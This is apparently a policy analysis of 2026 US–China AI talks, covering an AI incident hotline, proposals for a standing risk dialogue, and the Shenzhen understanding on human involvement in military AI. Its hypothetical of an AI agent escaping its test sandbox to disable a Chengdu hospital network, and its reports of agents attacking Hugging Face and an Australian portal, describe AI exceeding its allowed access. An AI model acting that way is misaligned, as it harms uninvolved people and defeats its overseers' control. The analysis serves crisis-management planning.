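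The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", as quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, but did not adopt the term. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than people, whereas the White House uses the term for AI in general. An official who understood "SI incident" in the researchers' sense might not report an ordinary AI agent that had broken into a foreign network.

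The leaders also described their aims differently. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Hindustan Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. Xi said at the White House that AI must always remain under human control. Lianhe Zaobao's *中美同意建立AI对话机制* reports that Trump said the day after the summit that the United States did not want to integrate its AI development with China's and wanted to keep its advantage. These positions are compatible with a warning line, since the two rivals could use one while continuing to compete.

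On September 28 a foreign reporter suggested to Guo Jiakun, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, that the new mechanism mostly reflected American thinking. The reporter said China had favoured a broad multilateral approach that included ethics and human control, while Washington wanted a narrower one focused on safety and early warning. Guo did not dispute this, according to the Hong Kong news agency ET Net. He repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, and said China was willing to stay in contact with Washington through the dialogue. The timing fits the reporter's reading, since the channel appeared in both governments' lists within a week of Bessent's proposal.

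### Trade officials in charge

Diplomats and national security officials led the Geneva talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* observes that Beijing seemed at the time to treat AI talks as a way to stabilise the wider relationship, much as it had treated climate talks. In 2026, a treasury secretary and a vice premier who already negotiate trade are leading the talks.

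This arrangement has some advantages, because the trade teams meet often and were preparing a summit at which both presidents wanted results. But as far as is publicly known, defense officials again have no role in the dialogue. Bessent and He would need their help if an AI agent moved from a civilian network into a military one. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command, or similarly critical infrastructure, should quickly reach both countries' leaders, but neither government has explained who would pass it on.

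Keeping chip controls off the agenda is also harder when the same officials negotiate both AI and trade. MacCarthy and Schonander want the AI talks kept separate from export controls, partly so that neither side can demand chips in return for a safety measure. Bessent and He can follow that rule in the AI meeting, but they will still remember what happened in the trade meeting. The two countries had agreed to extend their trade truce by only two months beyond November 10. If the truce collapsed, Beijing could cancel the AI sessions along with Bessent and He's other talks.

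The trade officials will also depend on other agencies for technical knowledge. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, no single American institution is clearly in charge of evaluating models, deciding on their release or reducing risks with China, and China has a similar problem. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries: companies and universities know the most about advanced AI, but only governments can manage a national crisis.

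MacCarthy and Schonander blame a related mismatch for the failure of the Geneva talks. They say the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent diplomats, so the discussion drifted into politics and trade. This explanation seems too simple, because the Chinese delegation also included the ministries for technology and industry. Their advice to pair senior officials with specialists is still sound, especially now that the senior officials are trade negotiators.

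### An AI agent in a hospital network

It was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested to VOA that the two governments would focus on incidents that do serious physical or economic harm, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's network and forcing the hospital to close.

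Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent that looks for weaknesses in software. The agent escapes from the test environment and enters the network of a hospital in Chengdu at 2 a.m. Two hours later, the hospital's laboratory system stops working and ambulances have to go to other hospitals. The hospital's engineers can see that the intruder is using servers in the United States, but they do not know who is responsible.

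| Step | What would have to happen | Not yet settled |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic reporting | The company tells the US government that its agent has escaped | Which companies must report, to whom and how quickly |
| Threshold | An American official decides that the incident is serious enough to report to China | Which incidents count |
| Contact point | A duty officer in Washington sends a warning to one in Beijing, who alerts the hospital | Which offices take part, and whether their staff may answer without political approval |
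| Verification | Chinese officials check that the agent has stopped and look for signs of a deliberate attack | What evidence the Americans should provide |
| Protection of secrets | The Americans share what the hospital needs without explaining how the agent works | How the Chinese government may use or pass on the information |
| Follow-up | Engineers find the cause and the two governments review the response | Whether anyone must hold a review or publish its findings |

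No public document from either government had settled any of these points by the end of October.

The US government cannot warn Beijing about an escape it has not heard of. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. Even an honest company might be slow to discover an incident. OpenAI says it discovered only on July 20 that its agents had probably carried out the July 11–13 attack on Hugging Face. With a similar delay, the Chengdu hospital would have spent a week dealing with an unexplained attack before Washington could tell Beijing the cause.

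Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) acknowledge in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that reporting systems are underdeveloped in both countries. They favor starting on the channel anyway, because negotiating it will take time and the technology is advancing quickly. China included AI security incidents in its national emergency plan in 2025, alongside earthquakes and epidemics. The plan might help Chengdu respond to an incident, but it cannot make an American company report an escaped agent.

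The threshold determines when the warning goes out, and the published suggestions give different answers:

- Triolo considers unauthorised access by an autonomous agent to websites or other internet resources a likely trigger. The Chengdu incident would qualify at 2 a.m.
- Chan's standard of serious physical or economic harm would apply two hours later, when the laboratory system fails.
- Elmgren and Koh define an incident as an event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response. One hospital might not be enough, but forty hospitals with the same software would be.
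- Bessent's proposal covers incidents that could affect national security, and officials could argue for hours about whether a civilian hospital does.

A low threshold would give the hospital the earliest warning. It would also produce many messages about harmless intrusions, so the officers receiving them might start to ignore the channel. One solution is to set different thresholds for different kinds of message, such as a short automatic notice for any cross-border intrusion and an urgent call when lives are at risk. Elmgren and Koh also propose three tiers of use, drawing on an industry distinction between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one.

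Elmgren and Koh suggest the State Department as the contact point because it already runs the American end of a center for exchanging nuclear notifications. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main point of contact with the leading AI developers, would supply the technical knowledge. China's foreign ministry and Cyberspace Administration could fill the same roles in China. Elmgren and Koh proposed this before Bessent and He took charge, so other agencies may end up running the channel. They prefer civilian agencies because political disputes are especially likely to disrupt military contacts. They also consider the defense telephone link too slow, though its rules waive the usual notice in a crisis.

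As a simpler start, Xiao suggests that the relevant agencies in both countries name emergency contact points and build more formal arrangements later. This is probably the quickest option, since the two governments can exchange telephone numbers before they agree on what counts as an incident. It would still fail if the Chinese contact had to wait for political permission to answer, as seems to have happened with some military calls.

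Verification is harder because an intelligence service that had attacked the hospital on purpose could send the same message. Elmgren and Koh would limit the channel to technical facts and deal with attribution and clearly hostile state attacks elsewhere, which would keep the first exchange short. However, "our company's agent did this by accident" is a claim about who was responsible and why, and the Chinese government would have no reason to believe it without evidence.

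The Americans could make the message more credible by including facts that the hospital can check, such as the servers the agent is using, the accounts it has created, and the exact time the company will shut it down. If the intrusion stops at that time, Beijing will know that the sender can control the agent now. It still will not know whether anyone ordered the attack, the same problem that American and Chinese experts encountered in their exercise in Thailand.

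The hospital also needs to know which flaw the agent exploited. If American hospitals run the same software, that information could help Chinese hackers attack them before they install a fix. The company's full logs might also reveal how its agent plans an attack, which would interest a rival developer. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful when relations are tense, but that its survival would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. The first message could therefore contain only what the hospital needs to stop the damage, and details of the flaw could follow once a fix is available.

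### The IAPS proposal for a standing dialogue

The last step, the review, needs people who still meet after the emergency has ended. Godek and Elmgren, also writing for IAPS, propose a standing US–China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue. It would have four functions:

1. develop shared definitions and categories for AI risks and incidents;
2. exchange information regularly on risks, incidents and each country's rules;
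3. establish procedures for notifying each other of incidents;
4. consult after an incident and review what happened.

A coordinating group led by appointed representatives would supervise several subgroups, which the governments would set up in phases. The subgroups would bring together technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists, and cover military and civilian AI. Godek and Elmgren adapted the structure from the MMCA, the maritime safety agreement between the US and Chinese armed forces.

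In the Chengdu case, the American officer would use the shared definitions to decide whether to send a warning, and the procedure to find out where to send it. The review, which a telephone line alone would not provide, might then find that the company had noticed the escape at 2:30 but had not known whom to call. The governments could correct that before the next accident.

The September agreement covers only part of this design. The governments have agreed to exchange views and create a channel, but they have not announced any work on definitions or reviews, and the agreement leaves out the military half. A body with many subgroups also needs staff from agencies that have not yet worked out who is in charge of AI risk at home.

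Elmgren and Koh's channel would be easier to set up. It would be voluntary and narrow, with no enforceable commitments. The two offices would exchange routine messages between emergencies to keep their staff in practice and detect broken links early. Elmgren, who co-wrote both proposals, does not present them as alternatives. The channel could operate within or alongside a standing dialogue.

### What the talks are for

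Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, wants the talks to produce limits on AI. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, he favours safety agreements that would restrict Chinese AI development to some extent and put "modest constraints" on American AI. One such limit might require developers to keep agents with hacking skills off the public internet during tests. If that limit worked, the Chengdu hospital would never need a warning. But each government would want proof that the other's laboratories complied, and McGuire also wants tighter export controls to keep the largest possible American lead. Beijing would be accepting limits on its AI from a country openly trying to hold it back. After the September summit, McGuire said its modest results might be close to the most the relationship would allow.

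Triolo has a more limited aim. He does not expect arms control, but thinks the talks could create a "crisis management mechanism" with red lines, meaning acts that both governments regard as unacceptable. He would have them cover AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, stolen models and use by third parties. A red line might put hospitals off limits to AI-enabled attacks. This would give a warning more force, because both governments would already have agreed that the act was wrong. However, it would do little to address an AI agent that attacked a hospital without being told to.

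MacCarthy and Schonander think even this is too much to expect of the next phase. They want specialists to discuss regularly, without bargaining, how each country tests models and reduces their risks. Each government would adopt the safeguards it considered useful, whatever the other did. They call this approach "parallel", a term they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Their example is the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, in which each president endorsed a restraint that his country had its own reasons to accept.

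An exchange of this kind is easier to start and harder to use as leverage, because neither side has made a concession it could withdraw. It works best for safeguards that benefit a country acting alone, such as a better way to stop an agent from escaping. It helps much less when safeguards put a developer at a competitive disadvantage. If an American company delayed a model for three months of extra tests, a Chinese competitor could use the time to catch up, and a Chinese company that waited would face the same problem. Better information about testing does not remove the incentive to avoid the delay. McGuire has a point in such cases, because each side may adopt such safeguards only if the other does too.

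So far the governments have chosen something close to MacCarthy and Schonander's approach. They promise in their texts to "exchange views", and the incident channel includes the communications part of Triolo's mechanism but not his red lines. The texts do not limit the development of AI.

Sceptics doubt that the other side wants safety at all. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, Trump had earlier dismissed fears that AI threatened human survival as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese state media had called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" meant to help the United States. Elmgren and Koh discuss a more practical worry, that China will demand concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier bilateral mechanisms. They answer that neither government will hold up a channel that both believe they need. That may be true during negotiations, but after an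 accident the injured country could still refuse to talk until it got something in return.

Others suspect that a government might use the talks to delay binding rules, a possibility Kimmel also raised in his survey of former negotiators. The 18-week wait for a first session is consistent with that suspicion, but also with Quartz's account of ministries that had not decided whom to send. Governments could also use the talks to gather intelligence. Beijing would learn what an American agent can do from a report on the Chengdu incident, and Washington would learn from China's questions how much the hospital's engineers had been able to trace. Limiting messages to the facts needed to stop the damage would reduce this risk but make the explanation less convincing.

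Another fear, that nobody would answer a hotline call, has more evidence behind it. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* treats an unanswered call to the Chinese military as a possible sign of what would happen after a politically sensitive AI incident.

Before the November round, Sisson told VOA that she expected no major breakthrough but thought a modest agreement could be a foundation for later work. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University wanted each government to begin by explaining how it saw the risks of advanced AI and what it could do at home to reduce them. The two governments could start with a case that involved neither military, such as the OpenAI agent in the Australian portal. American officials could explain when they learned of the intrusion and whom they told, and Chinese officials could say what they would have wanted to know if the portal had been Chinese.

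## November 2026: the Shenzhen understanding on human involvement in military decisions

Trump and Xi held their third meeting of 2026 in Shenzhen on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI talks, said the two presidents had agreed that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI. But China's published account of the meeting does not mention the armed forces. If Xi did agree, this was the presidents' first shared principle on human control in conventional war.

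### Who said what

Bessent spoke to the television channel CNBC after returning from China. He used "SI", for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. The Straits Times quotes him describing the understanding in three ways:

- humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes";
- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

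The first version covers every military decision an AI system makes, while the other two cover only major ones. The third applies to the launch of an operation, but the second could also apply to what the AI does after the launch. Bessent may not have intended these differences, since he was answering questions on television, but there is no publicly available official text showing which version the presidents accepted.

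According to Xinhua's Chinese readout, Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI safety risks. He also said that they should 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下, which Global Times (2026) translates as "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The readout does not mention weapons, armed forces or military decisions. Its sentence on AI comes at the end of a paragraph about trade, drugs, illegal immigration and telephone fraud. Its list of those present includes Foreign Minister Wang Yi and Vice Premier He Lifeng, Bessent's counterpart in the AI talks. The list names no defense official, but it ends with "and others".

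Xi's words were not new either. According to Xinhua's September readout of the White House meeting, he had already called there for keeping AI technology under human control. He also mentioned the AI dialogue and the danger of misuse, neither of which appears in the Shenzhen readout.

Trump's remarks were vaguer than Bessent's. He told NBC on the day of the meeting that both leaders thought some limits on super intelligence would be good, at least minimal ones. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張 (2026), in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*. Mint cites a Fox News report in which Trump said both leaders wanted regulations. He does not mention military decisions in either report. His comments still marked a change from September, when he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

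Xinhua also reported that Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and 超级智能, the Chinese for "super intelligence", Trump's term. It used the ordinary Chinese word for AI when reporting Xi's remarks in November, as it had for both men's remarks in September.

No joint text or White House fact sheet on the bilateral meeting is known to exist, so there are at least two possible explanations for the difference between Bessent's account and Xinhua's.

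Beijing may have left out something Xi said about military AI, as it did in its main readout from Lima. Xinhua published its Shenzhen account before Bessent's interview, so the omission was not a denial of what Bessent said.

Alternatively, Bessent may have taken Xi's general sentence to include the armed forces, a reasonable inference because AI that always remains under human control would remain so in a war. This reading also fits Trump's admission that the two leaders had not discussed definitions. The meeting lasted about an hour and also covered trade, Taiwan and Iran, which left little time to work out what counts as a major military operation. This explanation seems more likely, but a short exchange about military AI could have taken place without appearing in either readout.

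The military understanding stays at the first level of the five-level scale because only one government has described it. There is a stronger case for placing the broader idea that people should control AI at the second level, because Xi's sentence resembles Bessent's earlier call for human judgment to stay "firmly in command".

### A wider promise in a weaker form

The Shenzhen understanding would cover much more military activity than the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, but there is far less evidence that both governments accepted it.

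| | Lima, November 2024 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision covered | The use of nuclear weapons | Any military decision AI makes, or only the launch of major operations |
| Form | The same sentence in both governments' accounts | Remarks in a television interview |
| Who announced it | The White House and China's foreign ministry | Bessent; Xinhua reported only a general call for human control of AI |
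| Undefined terms | "Human control" | "Involved", "major" and "SI" |
| Means of checking | None | None |

"Involved" is a weaker term than "control". A technician who watches a screen during an attack is involved in it, even if they cannot stop it. A commander might be involved before the attack, by setting limits on what a weapon may do, or during it, by approving each target.

"Major" could refer to the size of an operation or to its consequences. Suppose an American drone on patrol near Taiwan sinks a Chinese coast guard ship without an order. The operation involved one drone, so a Pentagon lawyer could call it minor, but the Chinese government would probably disagree. Many of the accidents that American and Chinese experts have worried about since 2019 would also involve small operations.

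"SI" might exclude older automatic weapons that follow fixed rules, or it might include any software that chooses a target.

As of November 28, neither government had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). It is also unclear who would carry it out. Bessent runs the AI talks but has no authority over the armed forces, and an instruction to American commanders would have to come from the president or the defense secretary.

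### Three test cases

The table applies Bessent's broadest version of the promise, his narrowest version and Xi's sentence to particular weapons to show what each would require. In Xi's sentence, "human control" is assumed to mean what it does in China's 2022 working paper, which says people must be able to suspend a weapon at any time.

| Case | Broad: a human in any military decision AI makes | Narrow: a human in the launch of major operations | Xi: AI always under human control |
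|---|---|---|---|
| A person launches a drone swarm, which then picks its own targets | Fails, unless setting the limits counts as involvement | Passes | Passes while operators can recall it |
| A ship's missile defense fires automatically | Fails, unless switching it on counts as involvement | Passes | Passes if the crew can switch it off |
| An officer approves an AI-proposed strike within seconds | Passes | Passes | Passes, at least on paper |

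In a hypothetical case, an officer sends a swarm of 100 drones to destroy radar vehicles in an area 30 kilometers across. For the next 40 minutes, the drones search, decide which vehicles are radars and attack them. The narrow version allows this because a person launched the operation. The broad version seems to prohibit it because the drones make about 100 choices about what to destroy without anyone taking part. A government could reply that the officer was involved in all of those choices by choosing the area, time and type of target.

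Bessent's remaining version, that SI should not be autonomous in major military actions, is harder to apply here. If the attack counts as major, the drones are acting autonomously in a major military action for 40 minutes, even though a person started it.

The swarm may be under human control when it takes off, but an enemy will probably jam its radio link, and then nobody can recall the drones. A strict reading of "always" in Xi's sentence would require them to stop attacking when they lose contact, which would make them much less useful in a war between two countries with good jammers.

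A ship's radar may not detect a sea-skimming missile until it is about 25 kilometers away. At the speed of sound, the missile then arrives in a little over a minute, and at three times the speed of sound in about 25 seconds. The US and Chinese navies therefore have guns that can detect, track and fire at incoming missiles without waiting for a sailor to approve each shot.

The narrow version permits these guns because defending one ship is not a major operation. The broad version would prohibit automatic fire if it required a person to take part in every shot. It is very unlikely that either president meant to give up such a basic defense after an hour's conversation. The two governments could avoid the problem by counting the captain's decision to switch the gun on as human involvement, or by arguing that a gun with fixed rules is not AI. But the first solution would also make the swarm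 easier to justify, since an officer decides to switch that on too.

Suppose an AI system analyzes satellite images and recommends striking 60 missile launchers along a coast. A general looks at the list for ten seconds and approves it. That is one-sixth of a second per target, too little time to check even one. Yet a human was involved, a human launched the operation, and the general could have refused.

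This strike satisfies every reading in the table, although the human contributes almost nothing to it and it could start a war. The American experts' definition of meaningful human control, in the glossary from the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, requires an informed decision, so the strike would not meet it. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew had about a minute to decide and shot it down, killing both airmen. Human involvement did not prevent the mistake because the crew had little except the machine's classification to go on.

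Bessent probably meant something close to his narrow version. Neither country's existing policy requires a person to approve each target, so the broad version would force both to rewrite their rules, and neither has announced plans to do so. The narrow version would require no change, but it would still rule out a system that started a war by itself, and that restriction has some value as the systems become more capable.

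### What the armed forces are building

Published military programs give some idea of whether either country expects the understanding to constrain it. The American ones are much better documented.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, six days after Trump and Xi met at the White House. He said that cheap computing, superintelligence and commercial manufacturing had spread low-cost, precise strikes, and that the United States now needed "both quality and quantity" (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*).

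The command does not exist yet. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president can create it but must notify Congress within 60 days. The Senate would have to confirm its four-star commander, and some of the budget powers Hegseth described may require a new law. Southern Command, which covers Central and South America and the Caribbean, already has a separate body of the same name, which it announced in April in *Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

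Other parts of the plan are moving faster. Hegseth launched Project Agincourt, under which the Pentagon's office for unmanned systems will plan the command and, in the meantime, coordinate spending on autonomous systems. On October 1 the acting secretary of the Army ordered faster fielding of several kinds of autonomous system by fiscal year 2028, which begins in October 2027. They include combat vehicles, systems for finding targets and "autonomous fires", the Army's word for artillery, rockets and missiles. The term could apply whether or not a person chooses the targets, since an autonomous launcher could drive itself to a firing position and then wait for a person's order.

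Two projects in the War Department's AI Acceleration Strategy are closer to the test cases. One is to develop AI-powered swarms and the other "battle management agents", which could produce the kind of recommendation the general approved in ten seconds. The strategy also aims to turn intelligence into weapons more quickly.

The way the Pentagon plans to choose among these systems could also reduce the human role. In a letter of October 19, Project Agincourt's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote that competitions, exercises and combat performance would determine which systems the department expands and which it cuts, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. This is a sensible way to avoid buying drones that do not work, but a swarm that waits for a person to approve each target will often perform worse than one that does not, particularly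 when the enemy is jamming its link. Unless the tests also reward good human judgment, they will favor swarms that do not wait for approval.

None of this violates the narrow version of the understanding, since a person can launch each of these systems. There is also no public sign that the Shenzhen meeting changed the plans. Vincent reported that Project Agincourt's leaders issued an internal memo at the end of November, less than two weeks after the meeting, with near-term deadlines for establishing the command.

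China is pursuing similar weapons, but outsiders know less about how it intends to use them. Its 2019 defense white paper described intelligent warfare as on the horizon. In September 2025 the PLA paraded uncrewed combat aircraft, submarines and ground vehicles through Beijing, but observers could not tell from the parade whether the equipment can choose targets, how well it works or what an officer must approve. China has published no detailed counterpart to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, so an American official trying to judge whether the PLA was keeping the Shenzhen promise would have no written procedure to start from.

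### The declaration with Russia

On the same day, Trump and Xi met Russian President Vladimir Putin, and the three issued a declaration. Its four points, as given in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), cover reform of the United Nations, refined petroleum, the immunity of state officials and nuclear weapons, but not AI. The leaders reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

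*Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) reports that the White House and the Chinese and Russian foreign ministries all published the declaration, with differences mainly in the order of the names. The American and Chinese governments could therefore issue a common text in Shenzhen that day, but they included nothing about military AI in it. Russia's presence may be one reason, since Russia had opposed language like the Lima statement in multilateral bodies. Adding that statement to the fourth point would have extended it to Russia, the country with the most nuclear warheads, as Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University had proposed earlier in the year.

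The promised dialogue could still take up AI in nuclear warning systems, but the declaration sets no date for it. Bessent told CNBC there had been "very robust discussion" on containing the growth of nuclear weapons, according to Anews. Putin acknowledged that the declaration had no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, welcomed the sentence on nuclear war but said that "we need much more than rhetoric".

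### The AI talks in early December

Both governments announced in September that the next exchange in their AI dialogue would take place by or in November, but by early December there was no public report that it had. Either government might count the Shenzhen summit as the promised exchange, though neither is known to have said so, because Bessent and He were both there and Bessent said the leaders discussed AI.

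The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the scope and operation of the incident channel also remained unclear. No public document identified the offices or officers that would run it. Xi's reported remarks in Shenzhen did not mention the channel, although Bessent had spoken of it nine days earlier.

Other US–China contacts continued in November despite the delay on AI. The new Board of Trade held its first session by video on November 13, and its working group on agriculture met in Beijing on November 23 and 24, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). The two militaries held their crisis communication talks early in the month and their maritime talks in the same week as the summit.

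George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told The Straits Times that farm trade was simpler to advance than AI or chip controls, and that both governments might want to start with something easy so they could show results. Progress on AI was harder to measure than soybean shipments, because officials had not publicly agreed even on what counts as an AI incident.

The dispute over chips had also worsened. On November 16 the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips in data centers outside China, and Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day. Mint reports that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Bessent leads both the AI talks with China and one of the departments behind the restriction. He told CNBC that the limits on military AI had nothing to do with competition, but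 also argued that an American lead was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. Beijing can accept that distinction for military limits it also wants, but it has less reason to do so when asked to explain how its best models work.

Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times that the working teams should now communicate more to put the presidents' understandings from the summit into practice. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told The Straits Times that he was not surprised by the lack of detailed discussion of AI competition or chips, because Beijing was emphasizing the broad direction of relations. That emphasis might also explain why the readout does not mention military AI.

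Sun told the newspaper that frequent summits become valuable when they build institutions that "reduce the need for presidential intervention in every dispute". The military understanding does not meet that standard yet. If an American drone attacked a Chinese ship by mistake, nothing the presidents said in Shenzhen would give officials in either government a new duty.

The two leaders did agree to draw up an action plan for what they called a constructive relationship of strategic stability. The plan could give officials such duties, but its contents were not public. Trump and Xi also expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. There was no public sign that AI was on the agenda, and because the trade truce was due to expire on January 10, 2027, trade could easily take up most of the meeting.

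In Miami, the two governments could strengthen the understanding most simply by publishing the same sentence, as they did in Lima. A sentence based on Bessent's narrow version would reach the third level of the scale without requiring either army to change a weapon. To cover the case of the general who approves 60 targets in ten seconds, the sentence would also have to specify what a person must know before approving a strike. Writing that would require help from defense officials, who have had no known role in the AI talks so far.
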